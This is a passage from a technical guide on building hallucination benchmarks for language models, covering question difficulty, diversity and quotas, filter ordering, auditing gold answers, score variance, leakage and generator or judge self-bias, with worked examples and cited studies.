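Questions selected for difficulty can quickly become easier for newer models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark had come out the same year. On FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Parametric test and 55% fewer in the Search test. It averaged 68.8% across all four FACTS tests. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the best scores are probably higher now.

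Models have also improved on Humanity's Last Exam. When its questions were chosen, none of the leading models tested could answer any of them, but Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini 3 has since scored 48.4%.

Questions don't become easier at the same pace for every developer's models. In the December 2025 results from Cheng and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6% of the FACTS Parametric questions correctly, while GPT-5.1 scored 43.2%, lower than the older GPT-5. New models may improve mainly at reasoning or using tools, which helps little with recalling an obscure fact.

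A score can also rise for reasons other than better knowledge. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark by Haas and colleagues on new models, suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions. FACTS has some protection against this because half of its questions are private.

Instructions also affect how often models decline to answer. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that there was no penalty for a wrong answer and that a guess was more useful than "I don't know". When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. Across the models Epoch AI retested, the average decline rate fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI withdrew its older scores because they weren't comparable. The new instruction makes it easier to compare what models know, but the test no longer shows whether they decline when unsure, which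 is half of what a hallucination benchmark should measure.

Once the questions become easy, a builder can select new ones that the latest models fail. But these models will miss few sound questions, so a larger share of their failures will come from wrong gold answers. This share also grows as models improve on an existing benchmark. If 3% of its gold answers are wrong, they can account for up to 13% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 76.4%, and up to 60% for a model that scores 95%. Before replacing a benchmark that seems nearly solved, its builder should check the gold answer to every question that the best models still miss.

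## Diversity across the set and the order of the filters

A set of a thousand questions can lack diversity even if every question is distinct, answerable, objective and difficult. For example, every question might ask for a different person's date of birth. A model that recalls dates poorly would score badly on that set, even if it answers other kinds of questions accurately. A duplicate filter can't fix this, because it compares two questions at a time, and no two of these questions are about the same person.

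*AURA-QG* (K, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya, 2025) measures non-redundancy and coverage separately. For each question, a program finds the sentence or list in the document that is most likely to hold the answer. Non-redundancy falls when several questions lead to the same place, and coverage is the share of the document's main sentences and lists that the questions reach. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 191 questions about a complete car manual. The questions scored 95.1% for non-redundancy and 6.2% for coverage. The gap is mostly due to the manual's length, since 191 questions can't reach thousands of sentences. A benchmark doesn't need a question on every sentence, but its builder should know whether the questions all came from one chapter.

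### Dimensions and measures

A set can vary along at least five dimensions:

| Dimension | What varies | A set without it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject of the question | Only lighthouses |
| Source | The documents and their publishers | Only one encyclopedia |
| Question type | What the question asks for, such as an event, a cause or a comparison | Only "when" questions |
| Answer type | The form of the gold answer, such as a date, a person or a number | Only years |
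| Depth | How specialized the fact is, and how many facts the answer combines | Only facts from opening sentences |

If the builder can sort questions into categories, entropy measures how evenly they are spread:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over all categories)

Here p is the share of questions in a category. If 100 questions are split evenly among dates, people, places and numbers, H is 2 bits. If 97 ask for dates and the other three ask for a person, a place and a number, H is about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of categories, which is 4 for the even set and about 1.2 for the uneven one.

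K and colleagues calculate entropy over question words such as "what", "why" and "how", then adjust it for the number of questions. The adjustment makes sets of different sizes hard to compare, so the unadjusted formula is safer. For example, with eight possible question words and an entropy of 2 bits, 16 questions score 0.33 and 160 questions with the same mix score 0.83.

They also asked people to choose the better of two question sets for each of 24 passages. Coverage matched their choice 19 times, entropy 14 times and non-redundancy 12 times, with 12 being the number expected from guessing. This is a small sample, but it suggests that counting question words captures little of what readers value, since "what" can introduce a question about almost anything.

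Embeddings can measure diversity without categories. Filice, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings*, calculate the average similarity between the embeddings of all the questions in a set, so a lower average means more diversity. They also replace every word with its part of speech and compress the resulting file. Repetitive text compresses well, so a thousand questions of the form "In what year was [name] born?" would shrink to very little, even if the different names made their embeddings dissimilar.

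Neither measure distinguishes varied questions from nonsensical ones. A generator whose questions aren't based on the document will also produce a widely spread set, so diversity figures should be reported with a measure of validity.

Shashidhar and colleagues reported both validity and diversity for the generators they compared using YourBench. Their diversity score combines the spread of the question embeddings with the entropy of the groups those embeddings form. o3 mini produced a higher share of valid questions than Qwen2.5 32B (96% against 81%), but its questions were far less varied.

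Qwen's questions may be the better starting point for a builder who filters afterwards, because human review can catch the extra invalid questions, but filtering can't add variety to a narrow set. If each model writes 1,000 questions and a judge accepts 95% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones, about 808 of Qwen's questions remain, 4.7% of them invalid. For o3 mini, 920 remain and 0.9% are invalid.

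### Quotas

A quota fixes how many questions, or what share of them, fall into each category. Filice and colleagues' tool, DataMorgana, applies quotas during generation. The user describes the categories in ordinary language and gives each one a probability. For every question, the tool picks a document, draws one category from each classification, and puts their descriptions into the prompt. Because the draws are random, the set meets the quotas only on average. If a category has a probability of 25%, a set of 200 questions will usually contain between 44 and 56 questions from it.

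The default settings classify questions in five ways: factual or open-ended, with or without an introductory remark, four styles of phrasing, wording close to the document or far from it, and expert or novice user. That makes 64 combinations. Someone building a hallucination benchmark would have to switch off the open-ended half.

Sampling independently across every classification, such as topic and answer type, avoids a hidden imbalance. Otherwise, a set could be split evenly between science and sport, and between dates and names as answers, even though every science question has a date as its answer. A model that is weak on dates would then appear weak on science.

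Filice and colleagues compared their tool with a fixed prompt that changes only the document. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the questions. Claude also rated the answerability of 200 questions from each set, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling:

| Documents | Average similarity, fixed prompt | Average similarity, DataMorgana | Answerability, fixed prompt | Answerability, DataMorgana |
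|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.068 | 0.052 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Coronavirus research | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Government information for citizens | 0.260 | 0.178 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Internal government reports | 0.396 | 0.213 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The questions became more varied and less answerable on all four collections. Filice and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompt produces more answerable questions because it doesn't constrain their type. A quota can require a comparison question about a document with nothing to compare, much as ANAH's prompt required ten questions from a short entry. But more variety doesn't always make questions less answerable. On the coronavirus papers, an older method that first breaks each document into statements scored 0.99 for answerability and also produced more varied questions than the fixed prompt.

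Applying quotas after the answerability check avoids this pressure on the generator but discards more questions. *BenchBench* (2026), which tests how well models design benchmarks, applies quotas during generation but then has a fixed panel of models answer every question, partly to separate faulty questions from hard ones.

The right quotas depend on what the score is for. DataMorgana's users try to match the questions they expect from their own customers or staff, while Haas and colleagues removed questions from overrepresented topics and answer types in SimpleQA. The quotas can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model answers 70% of science questions and 40% of sport questions correctly, and another answers 50% and 65%. With equal quotas, the second model leads by 57.5% to 55%. If 60% of the questions are about science and the rest about sport, the first leads by 58% to 56%. A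 builder should therefore publish the results for each topic as well as the total.

### Choosing questions jointly

Filtering questions for one property at a time can make the set worse on another. For example, the hardest questions may all concern one topic, and the most varied ones may be easy. The alternative is to combine the criteria in one formula and choose the set with the best score.

An early example is the work of Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*. GPT-4 proposes topics and writes questions about them from Wikipedia articles, another model answers, and its accuracy guides the next proposals. Topics must come from a list that the user considers important, and each receives a score:

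score of a topic = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

The two β values are weights. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, and separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is high when results on existing benchmarks poorly predict how the models rank. In the search, Gemini Pro, one of the strongest models on existing history benchmarks, did worse than some much smaller models on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

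This method scores whole topics, so it can't prefer one question to another within a topic, and the formula has no term for repetition. A builder who selects single questions could use this one instead:

value = quality + difficulty + novelty − w × (highest similarity to a question already chosen)

Each property ranges from 0 to 1, and w sets how heavily repetition counts. Novelty is a question's distance from the questions in public benchmarks, which a model may have seen in training. A greedy algorithm picks the question with the highest value, recalculates the values of the others, and repeats until the set is full.

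The next table shows the selection of three questions from five with w = 1. All the scores are invented. The similarities to the question about the opening year are 0.95, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.55, from the second row down. No remaining question is more similar to the one about basalt than to the one about the opening year.

| Question | Quality | Difficulty | Novelty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
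| In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse open? | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | **2.00** | – | – |
| When did Skarrow Lighthouse first open? | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| In what year did Skarrow Lighthouse get an electric lamp? | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Why did Ida Morrell choose basalt for Skarrow Lighthouse? | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.70 | **1.20** | – |
| Who was the last keeper of Skarrow Lighthouse? | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.05 | **1.05** |

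The algorithm picks one question about a year, one about a reason and one about a person. Without the penalty, it would have picked the questions in the top three rows, which all ask for a year and include the same question twice.

The selection depends heavily on the weight. With w = 0.5, the algorithm still picks the question about the opening year first and the one about the basalt second, but in the third round "When did Skarrow Lighthouse first open?" scores highest, at 1.425, even though it asks for the opening year again. Using a fixed limit on similarity as well as the penalty prevents this repetition.

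Adding up the terms also lets high scores on some terms offset a serious weakness in another. An unanswerable question with a quality of 0.2, a difficulty of 1.0 and a novelty of 0.9 would total 2.1 and enter the set before any of the five. Unanswerable questions therefore have to be removed before the formula is used to choose among the rest.

Greedy selection never undoes a choice, so it can miss the best combination. No known fast method finds the best combination in every case, so greedy selection still seems useful as an approximation. *SPEED-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for techniques that make models generate text faster, compared random samples with sets chosen for diversity. Over repeated builds, the diverse sets gave steadier results for each category and a more consistent order of categories.

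### QCRI's FactQA

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) uses joint selection for FactQA, a short-answer hallucination test that it regenerates periodically. QCRI lists the steps on aiXamine, its evaluation platform, and *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) explains the method behind them.

Generation starts from 24 broad topics. A language model suggests subtopics, the pipeline fetches Wikipedia pages on them, and the model writes three questions with answers for a paragraph. Each question must have the right form, an answer that follows from the paragraph, and a sufficient quality rating from a judge. Three small models then try the questions, and the pipeline uses their accuracy to choose harder or easier material for the next round. Eight rounds produced 2,708 candidates.

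A larger panel of open-weight models answered all the candidates, which gave each one a success rate p, the share of models that got it right. Deniz and colleagues then calculated four things:

- Difficulty is 1 − p.
- Separability is p × (1 − p), which is highest when half the models succeed.
- Novelty is the distance from the nearest question in existing benchmarks.
- Diversity is the smallest distance between any two chosen questions.

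Separability has the largest weight, 5. If difficulty had a weight of 1, the two terms would add up to a maximum of 1.8 for a question that 40% of models answer correctly, and to 1.0 for one that every model misses. The lower score is useful because a question that every model misses may have a wrong gold answer.

The diversity term depends only on the closest pair of questions, so a set in which every question asks for a date could score well. The greedy selection has the same limitation because it only enforces a minimum distance between questions. Most of the variety in FactQA must therefore come from the 24 topics and the instruction to avoid subtopics used in earlier rounds. aiXamine's list also includes a step that measures "ranking instability", described for a related test, aiXamine's *HelpfulnessBench*, as an estimate of how far each candidate would shift the ranking of models.

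The final set has 1,281 questions, 47% of the candidates. To find out whether the formula helped, Deniz and colleagues compared it with simpler selections of the same size. They scored each set from 0 to 1 on a combination of how consistently it ranked models and how many pairs of models it separated by more than one percentage point:

| Selection | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Random (average of 20 sets) | 0.835 |
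| Difficulty alone | 0.861 |
| Equal weights | 0.863 |
| Published weights | 0.863 |

The selected set scored a little over two standard deviations above random selection, but selecting by difficulty alone produced nearly all of the gain. When almost half the candidates are kept, any formula can improve only slightly on random selection. The comparison also doesn't show whether the selected set covers more kinds of knowledge, because the combined score measures only how well the set ranks models.

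The finished questions are uneven in quality. One asks what year the Byzantine Empire fell, which most models know. Another begins "According to demographic information about the United Arab Emirates" without naming the source. Most of the 24 models tested gave wrong answers to fewer than 15% of the questions, probably in part because the difficulty was set using older, mostly smaller models. The scoring also counts an admission of uncertainty as a success, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

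### When the order of filters matters

Some filters check each question on its own, for example whether it is answerable, whether it is objective, or whether a fixed panel of models gets it wrong. A builder can run these filters in any order and end up with the same questions. Other filters compare questions with one another, such as duplicate removal, topic quotas and rules like "keep the hardest 60%". Their results depend on which questions remain when they run.

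A generator might write both "Who designed Skarrow Lighthouse?" and "Who designed Skarrow Lighthouse, and how much did it cost?" from a passage that names the designer but doesn't give the cost. If the duplicate filter runs first, it may keep the longer question and drop the shorter one. The answerability check then rejects the longer question, which leaves the set with no question about the designer. If the answerability check runs first, it removes only the longer question, and the shorter one stays in the set.

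The argument for removing duplicates first is cost. Embeddings are very cheap, while each answerability check takes a call to a judge model. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, made up of 600 with no near-duplicate and 200 pairs of near-duplicates. Each question has an 80% chance of being answerable, independently of its partner, the duplicate filter keeps one of each pair at random, and the judge makes no mistakes:

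| Order | Judge calls | Different facts in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates, then judge | 800 | 640 |
| Judge, then remove duplicates | 1,000 | 672 |
| Group duplicates, judge one, and try its partner only if the first fails | 840 | 672 |

Removing duplicates first saves 200 calls but loses 32 facts. Grouping the duplicates without deleting any recovers all 32 with 40 extra calls. Near-duplicates often share a fault, so grouping would recover fewer facts in practice.

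A builder who cares only about the number of questions could use those 40 calls on new candidates and also expect 32 sound questions. But facts covered by several questions may be the most worth keeping.

Some pipelines remove duplicates before checking the questions. Deniz and colleagues do this for each batch, but their high similarity cutoff of 0.95 limits the harm by removing only near-identical questions. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) removes questions whose text is identical apart from capital letters, then has GPT-5.1 rate a random 10% of what remains. Identical questions are equally answerable, but their recorded answers can differ. A builder should compare those answers before deleting a copy, because if they conflict, at least one of them needs checking.

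When filters judge questions one by one, their order affects only how much work they take. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which prepares web text for training models, puts its fast, simple filters first so that the computationally heavy steps have less to process. The same applies to questions. Suppose an answerability check takes one call, and a difficulty test takes ten, because five models answer and a judge grades each reply. Of 1,000 candidates, 800 are answerable, and the models miss 20% of those and 95% of the rest. Checking answerability first takes 1,000 + 800 × 10 = 9,000 calls. Testing difficulty first takes 10,000 calls, plus 350 to check the questions the models miss, for a total of 10,350. Cheng and colleagues used the order that takes fewer calls for FACTS Parametric and left human review, the most expensive step, until last.

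### How a difficulty filter undoes a balance

A builder who balances the set and then selects for difficulty will probably lose the balance. In the QCRI results, models answered 31.7% of questions about numbers and statistics incorrectly, but fewer than 9% of those about years, decades and historical periods. If a set contains 500 questions of each kind and the builder keeps only those that a typical model misses, about 159 numerical questions and at most 45 of the others remain. The share of numerical questions rises from 50% to at least 78%.

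Haas and colleagues balanced the topics and answer types in SimpleQA Verified before running their last checks, which removed 18% of the remaining questions. After a cut that large, the categories need counting again.

The obvious remedy is to apply the quotas last and choose the hardest questions within each topic. This takes more candidates for topics that models know well, and it runs into the problem of wrong gold answers. The next table starts with 400 questions on each of three topics. As in the earlier example of a difficulty filter, 3% of the gold answers are wrong and a model fails 95% of those questions:

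| Topic | Sound questions the model fails | Kept from 400 | Candidates needed to keep 100 | Wrong gold answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 10% | 50 | 797 | 23% |
| History | 20% | 89 | 449 | 13% |
| Sport | 50% | 205 | 195 | 6% |

Without quotas, sport makes up about 60% of the filtered set. A quota of 100 questions per topic restores the balance, but nearly a quarter of the geography questions then have wrong gold answers, about four times the share in sport. A model's low score in geography could therefore reflect the builder's mistakes more than its own. Reviewers should spend most of their time on the topics that are easiest for models, and a builder who can't do that review would do better to accept a smaller quota for those topics.

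## Testing whether a finished question set measures well

A question set can pass every filter and still be a poor test. Its gold answers may be wrong, its scores may change from one run to the next, or it may rank models differently from a test that people already trust. These problems need separate checks because a set can have one without the others. Scores from only 50 questions are unstable even if every question is perfect, and a large set from a biased generator can produce the same wrong ranking every time.

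### Auditing a random sample

Reading every question takes a long time, so builders usually check a sample, which must be drawn at random from the finished set. Rong and colleagues audited only examples near their difficulty cutoff, so their audit could not give a fault rate for the whole set.

Suppose that reviewers find 6 faulty questions in a random sample of 200. The estimated fault rate is 3%, but another sample might have contained 3 faults or 10. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates for the whole set:

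(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of faults in the sample, n is the sample size, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. A set of 5,000 questions could therefore contain about 70 to 320 faulty ones.

| Faults found | Questions checked | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
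| 3 | 100 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 6 | 200 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for faults that reviewers miss. If reviewers notice only 80% of the faults in the sample, 6 recorded faults suggest 7 or 8 real ones. In HalluLens, 97.2% of gold answers passed review, but annotators could have missed faults because they saw only the reference text.

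A model's rating is a weaker substitute. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had Llama 4 Maverick rate the correctness of each gold answer from 1 to 10. Answers from all but the smaller generator models averaged above 9.5. An average of 9.5 could mean that every answer is nearly perfect, or that one in 18 scored 1 and the rest scored 10.

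Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) built *KnowHal*, a benchmark of questions about images. They used language models to help write eight question–answer pairs about each of 1,800 pictured subjects. In an audit of the pairs for 100 subjects, they accepted 725 of 800 (90.6%) without revision.

If the 800 pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be 88.4% to 92.5%. But eight pairs share each image, and one unclear photograph could spoil several of them. If the correlation within each group of eight is 0.3, which is only a guess, the effective sample size is 258 and the interval widens to about 86% to 94%.

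The audit also measured the drafts, not the finished benchmark. If the audited pairs were typical, about 1,350 of the 14,400 needed work. Three annotators then all had to approve every sample, so the final fault rate should be much lower. Although KnowHal's 90.6% is similar to YourBench's validity rate of about 85%, it is weak evidence about questions written from text, because reviewers of image questions have to check colors, positions and actions in a picture.

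### Repeating the test

Bang and colleagues ran the HalluLens short-answer test three times on 13 models, with 5,000 new questions each time. The standard deviation of each model's results across the three runs averaged 0.64 percentage points for the refusal rate, 1.01 for the hallucination rate among attempted answers, and 0.56 for the share of correct answers.

These figures are close to what the random choice of questions would produce by itself. For a model that answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the expected standard deviation is:

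√(p(1 − p)/n)

With the published scores and n = 5,000, this averages 0.58 points across the 13 models, compared with the measured 0.56. The models also ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their replies. So the new questions seem to add little variation beyond ordinary sampling.

The hallucination rate varies more because it excludes declined questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the time, which left only about 845 answers per run. With so few answers, chance alone would give its hallucination rate a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

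If two models are each scored once on separate question sets, and each score has a standard deviation of 1.01 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.01 × √2, or about 1.4 points, so a gap of less than about 2.8 points could easily be chance. Averaging three runs per model lowers that threshold to about 1.6 points. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had average hallucination rates of 51.30% and 50.19%, a gap of 1.11 points, so their order is uncertain unless both answered the same questions.

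Stable scores can still be wrong. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions and judged the replies in all three runs, so any systematic mistake it made would recur each time without raising the standard deviation. In a human check, 95.56% of its verdicts on whether an answer was correct were right. Its errors could therefore shift a score by more than the run-to-run variation.

### Fresh questions or fixed ones

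New questions protect a test from leakage, which happens when test questions end up in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA, an older fixed benchmark of common misconceptions, had lost much of its value because of leakage.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied seven models that generated their own benchmarks. Some of the models did relatively better on two public, human-written tests than on the generated ones, which the paper attributes to leakage of the public tests.

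Bang and colleagues overstate their case by calling their short-answer test "ungameable". The code and source articles are public, so a developer could generate thousands of similar questions and train a model on them. The model might then do well on the next fresh set without having seen any of its questions, though it would have to learn many facts from the articles, which is harder than memorizing 5,000 answers.

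A fixed set makes comparisons more precise because every model faces the same questions. Suppose two models each answer about half of 1,000 questions correctly. If they answer separate sets, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If they answer the same set and the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, because hard questions lower both scores. A fixed set also lets outsiders inspect a disputed question, correct its gold answer and recalculate every score.

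Fresh sets lose these benefits only when models are tested on different editions. A builder can generate a new set, test all the models on it at once, and then publish it with the models' replies. Retesting a few older models on each new edition would show whether the questions had become harder. The reference documents should also stay the same. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia pages collected in September 2023 but allow developers to substitute another version, which would add another difference between runs.

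### Changing the generator and the judge

Many published results come from modified versions of a benchmark. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, adapted HalluLens to test diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing it word by word. They replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the generator and the judge. One model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, appears in both sets of results:

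| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | HalluLens | Guo and Tan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 13.85% | 18.80% | +4.95 |
| Hallucinated when it answered | 85.22% | 86.92% | +1.70 |
| Correct | 12.73% | 10.62% | −2.11 |

If the typical standard deviations from HalluLens apply here, chance could explain the change in the hallucination rate but probably not the other two. The new generator may have written harder questions, or the new judge may have classified more replies as refusals. Guo and Tan also limited replies to 256 tokens, and their results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

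The judge, Gemini, could plausibly have caused the changes in the table. When people labeled 100 of the short answers, they disagreed with Gemini on 12, which is more than enough disagreement to produce those changes.

Results on invented plants, animals and medicines show the same pattern. Qwen treated 64.46% of the invented names as real in HalluLens and 79.55% in the new study. Both teams made the names by recombining parts of real ones, so differences in how a language model writes questions probably don't explain the gap. The gap could come from the judge or from a different mix of subjects, since Qwen had accepted 90% of the invented plants but only 38% of the medicines.

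To find the cause, a builder could have both judges grade the same replies, which shows the effect of the judge, and then have one judge grade replies to both sets of questions, which shows the effect of the questions.

Until someone does this, it is safer to compare models only within each study. Guo and Tan's main conclusion still holds because it compares models tested under the same conditions. Dream-7B, a diffusion model initialized with the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, hallucinated in 92.54% of its attempts, compared with 89.06% for Qwen2.5 7B itself. But Dream-7B's rate doesn't establish where it would fall in the HalluLens ranking, because one model tested in both studies isn't enough to tell whether changing the generator and judge affects all models equally.

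### YourBench's copy of MMLU

Researchers can test a benchmark's ranking of models by comparing it with an established benchmark's ranking. Shashidhar and colleagues used MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, for this comparison. For seven of its subjects, they gave YourBench a few Wikipedia pages and had it write new questions in the same style. Eight Qwen and Llama models from 2023 and 2024 answered both the original and the new questions, which produced 56 pairs of scores.

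They reported two kinds of correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their rankings agree. Both are 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for no relationship.

| Scores compared | Points | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's average over the seven subjects | 8 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Each model's score in each subject | 56 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

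The correlations use eight averaged points, one per model, as the paper's appendix states. Averaging each model's seven published scores reproduces both correlations. The main text incorrectly gives the number of points as seven, which would suggest one per subject.

The averages printed in the paper's own table are slightly different, and some don't match the subject scores beside them. If they were right, three models would change places, one by two ranks and two by one rank. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is:

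1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Here that is 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1) / (8 × 63), or about 0.93.

The perfect ranking is fragile because the models ranked second, third and fourth on the generated questions averaged 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.3%, each with a standard error of roughly one point. Another set of questions could well have put them in a different order. The general agreement is more convincing, since the models' averages ranged from 43% to 73%.

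The weak correlation across the 56 pairs looks like a serious problem, but it has a fairly harmless cause. Calculations from the published scores show that the subjects changed in difficulty by very different amounts:

| Subject | Average on MMLU | Average on generated questions | Spearman within the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 75% | 67% | 0.81 |
| Social science | 83% | 48% | 0.88 |
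| Virology | 51% | 58% | 0.92 |
| World religions | 81% | 53% | 0.93 |
| International law | 79% | 77% | 0.98 |
| Nutrition | 75% | 78% | 0.93 |
| Anatomy | 66% | 73% | 0.93 |

Within each subject, the two versions ranked the models similarly. Pooling the subjects hides this, because social science went from easiest to hardest while anatomy became easier. The generated questions were harder in only four subjects, although Shashidhar and colleagues describe them as consistently harder.

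A builder can conclude that the generated set orders these models much as MMLU does, but not that it reproduces their scores. A model that gets 50% in world religions and 80% in anatomy isn't necessarily weaker in religion. The test measured only accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether generated questions would rank models correctly by hallucination rate.

### Human and generated questions on the same texts

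Majurski and Matuszek ran a broader test, using 12 question-answering datasets that already paired texts with human-written questions. They took 100 texts from each dataset, had several models write new questions about them, and compared various models' scores on the new and human-written questions. As with YourBench, the correlation was higher for the ranking of models (Spearman's 0.91) than for their accuracy scores (Pearson's 0.74).

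Many of the human-written questions made no sense without the text, so Llama 4 Maverick rewrote them and added wrong options for the multiple-choice version. The comparison is therefore not purely between human and machine writing, and these changes may have made the human questions more like the generated ones.

Models scored slightly higher on the generated questions. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) also reports that benchmarks built from generated questions were easier, even though people often rated the questions as more valid than human-written ones. Checking the questions for correctness would not reveal this loss of difficulty.

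### Whether generators favor themselves

A generator may write questions that suit its own knowledge or wording. Yuan and colleagues measured this advantage with seven models that wrote mathematics and language-understanding tests. They first divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of all seven, then compared this relative score on the model's own test with its relative score on a human-written one:

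self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on the human test

Self-bias averaged 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. If the seven models average 50% on a test, a self-bias of 0.103 raises the score of the model that wrote the test by about five percentage points.

They then looked for the causes by changing one part of the human test at a time. In one variation, each model rewrote the human questions in its own style. In another, each model supplied its own answers to the human questions. To test the effect of subject matter, they had the models write the questions and used o3-mini in place of the human annotators.

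| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gold answers that the model repeats | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The parts add up to more than the total, so they presumably overlap. Wrong gold answers matter most by far, because a model gets credit for repeating its own mistakes.

This cause should be weaker when the gold answer comes from a document. If 3% of the gold answers are wrong, repeating the generator's mistakes can give a model an advantage of at most three points over one that always answers correctly. That is another reason to audit the gold answers. But a generator can still favor subjects or facts on which it is accurate, and an audit would not detect that.

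The advantage can grow when the same model also acts as judge. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara and translate them into English. They measured how much better each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Advantage in ranks, independent scoring | Advantage in ranks, model also judges |
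|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Each of the three models ranked itself first when it both wrote and judged the test. Xu and colleagues found that models write more repetitive and distinctive text in languages they know poorly. For example, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times. The effect of writing the texts may therefore be smaller for English factual questions. A judge with a recorded gold answer also has less room for favoritism than one that rates translations.

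These studies measured the advantage of the generator itself, not of other models from its developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, even after accounting for answer quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Generators could have a similar effect, since related models tend to make the same mistakes, but this would need to be measured separately.

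HalluLens includes a hallucination test about nonexistent businesses, events and products. When a single model invented all of them, the results depended on which model it was. Mistral Nemo did best on names it had invented itself, but Llama 3.1 405B did worse on its own names than on those from other models.

Bang and colleagues responded by having two models invent names and a third combine the names. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3 Sonnet in this group, the three models they tested stayed in the same order. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because three models would stay in the same order by chance one time in six.

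Yuan and colleagues had their generators share topic ideas, reword one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct the gold answers. They then combined the tests, giving more weight to those whose results agreed with the overall results. This reduced self-bias to nearly zero and raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

### Writing questions by hand

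Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote 200 questions about electrical power systems by hand for *PS-HalluBench* because model-generated questions might carry over the model's assumptions and patterns of reasoning. Two of the researchers independently prepared reference answers and compared them. They checked numerical answers with engineering software.

The drawback is that the set has only 200 questions, 40 in each of five categories. GPT-5.1 answered 61% correctly and Qwen3.5 27B answered 55%, but the 95% margin on that difference is about 10 points either way, assuming their results are independent. For a score near 50% in a single category, the margin is about 15 points.

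Automation makes larger question sets affordable. Generating questions for seven MMLU subjects with YourBench cost less than $15 in total and took under five minutes per subject. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points with 200 questions and about 1.4 points with 5,000. Automation also lets a builder replace questions when they leak or go out of date.

The choice between a small handmade set and a large generated one depends on whether sampling error or generator bias is larger. A bias of three points is hard to notice with 200 questions but decisive with 5,000, and adding more questions from the same generator won't reduce it. Chowdhury and colleagues did not measure how much bias they avoided, and people who write questions by hand also have favorite topics and blind spots. A small handmade set is reasonable for a specialist field where experts can check every answer,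 but it is usually too imprecise for ranking many similar models.

If none of the tested models is related to the generator, self-bias matters much less. If some are, a builder can have two competing models write half the questions each and report the scores separately. These results are invented:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by A | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
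| Questions written by B | 55% | 57% | −2 points |

Models A and B each win on the questions they wrote, A by 8 points and B by 2. If both gain equally from writing the questions, that advantage is 5 points and A's real lead is 3. If A gains more than B, the 3-point figure overstates A's lead. The same calculation can measure how much a judge model favors its own replies. A builder can keep the two effects separate by having a third developer's model grade the replies when measuring the advantage from writing the questions.
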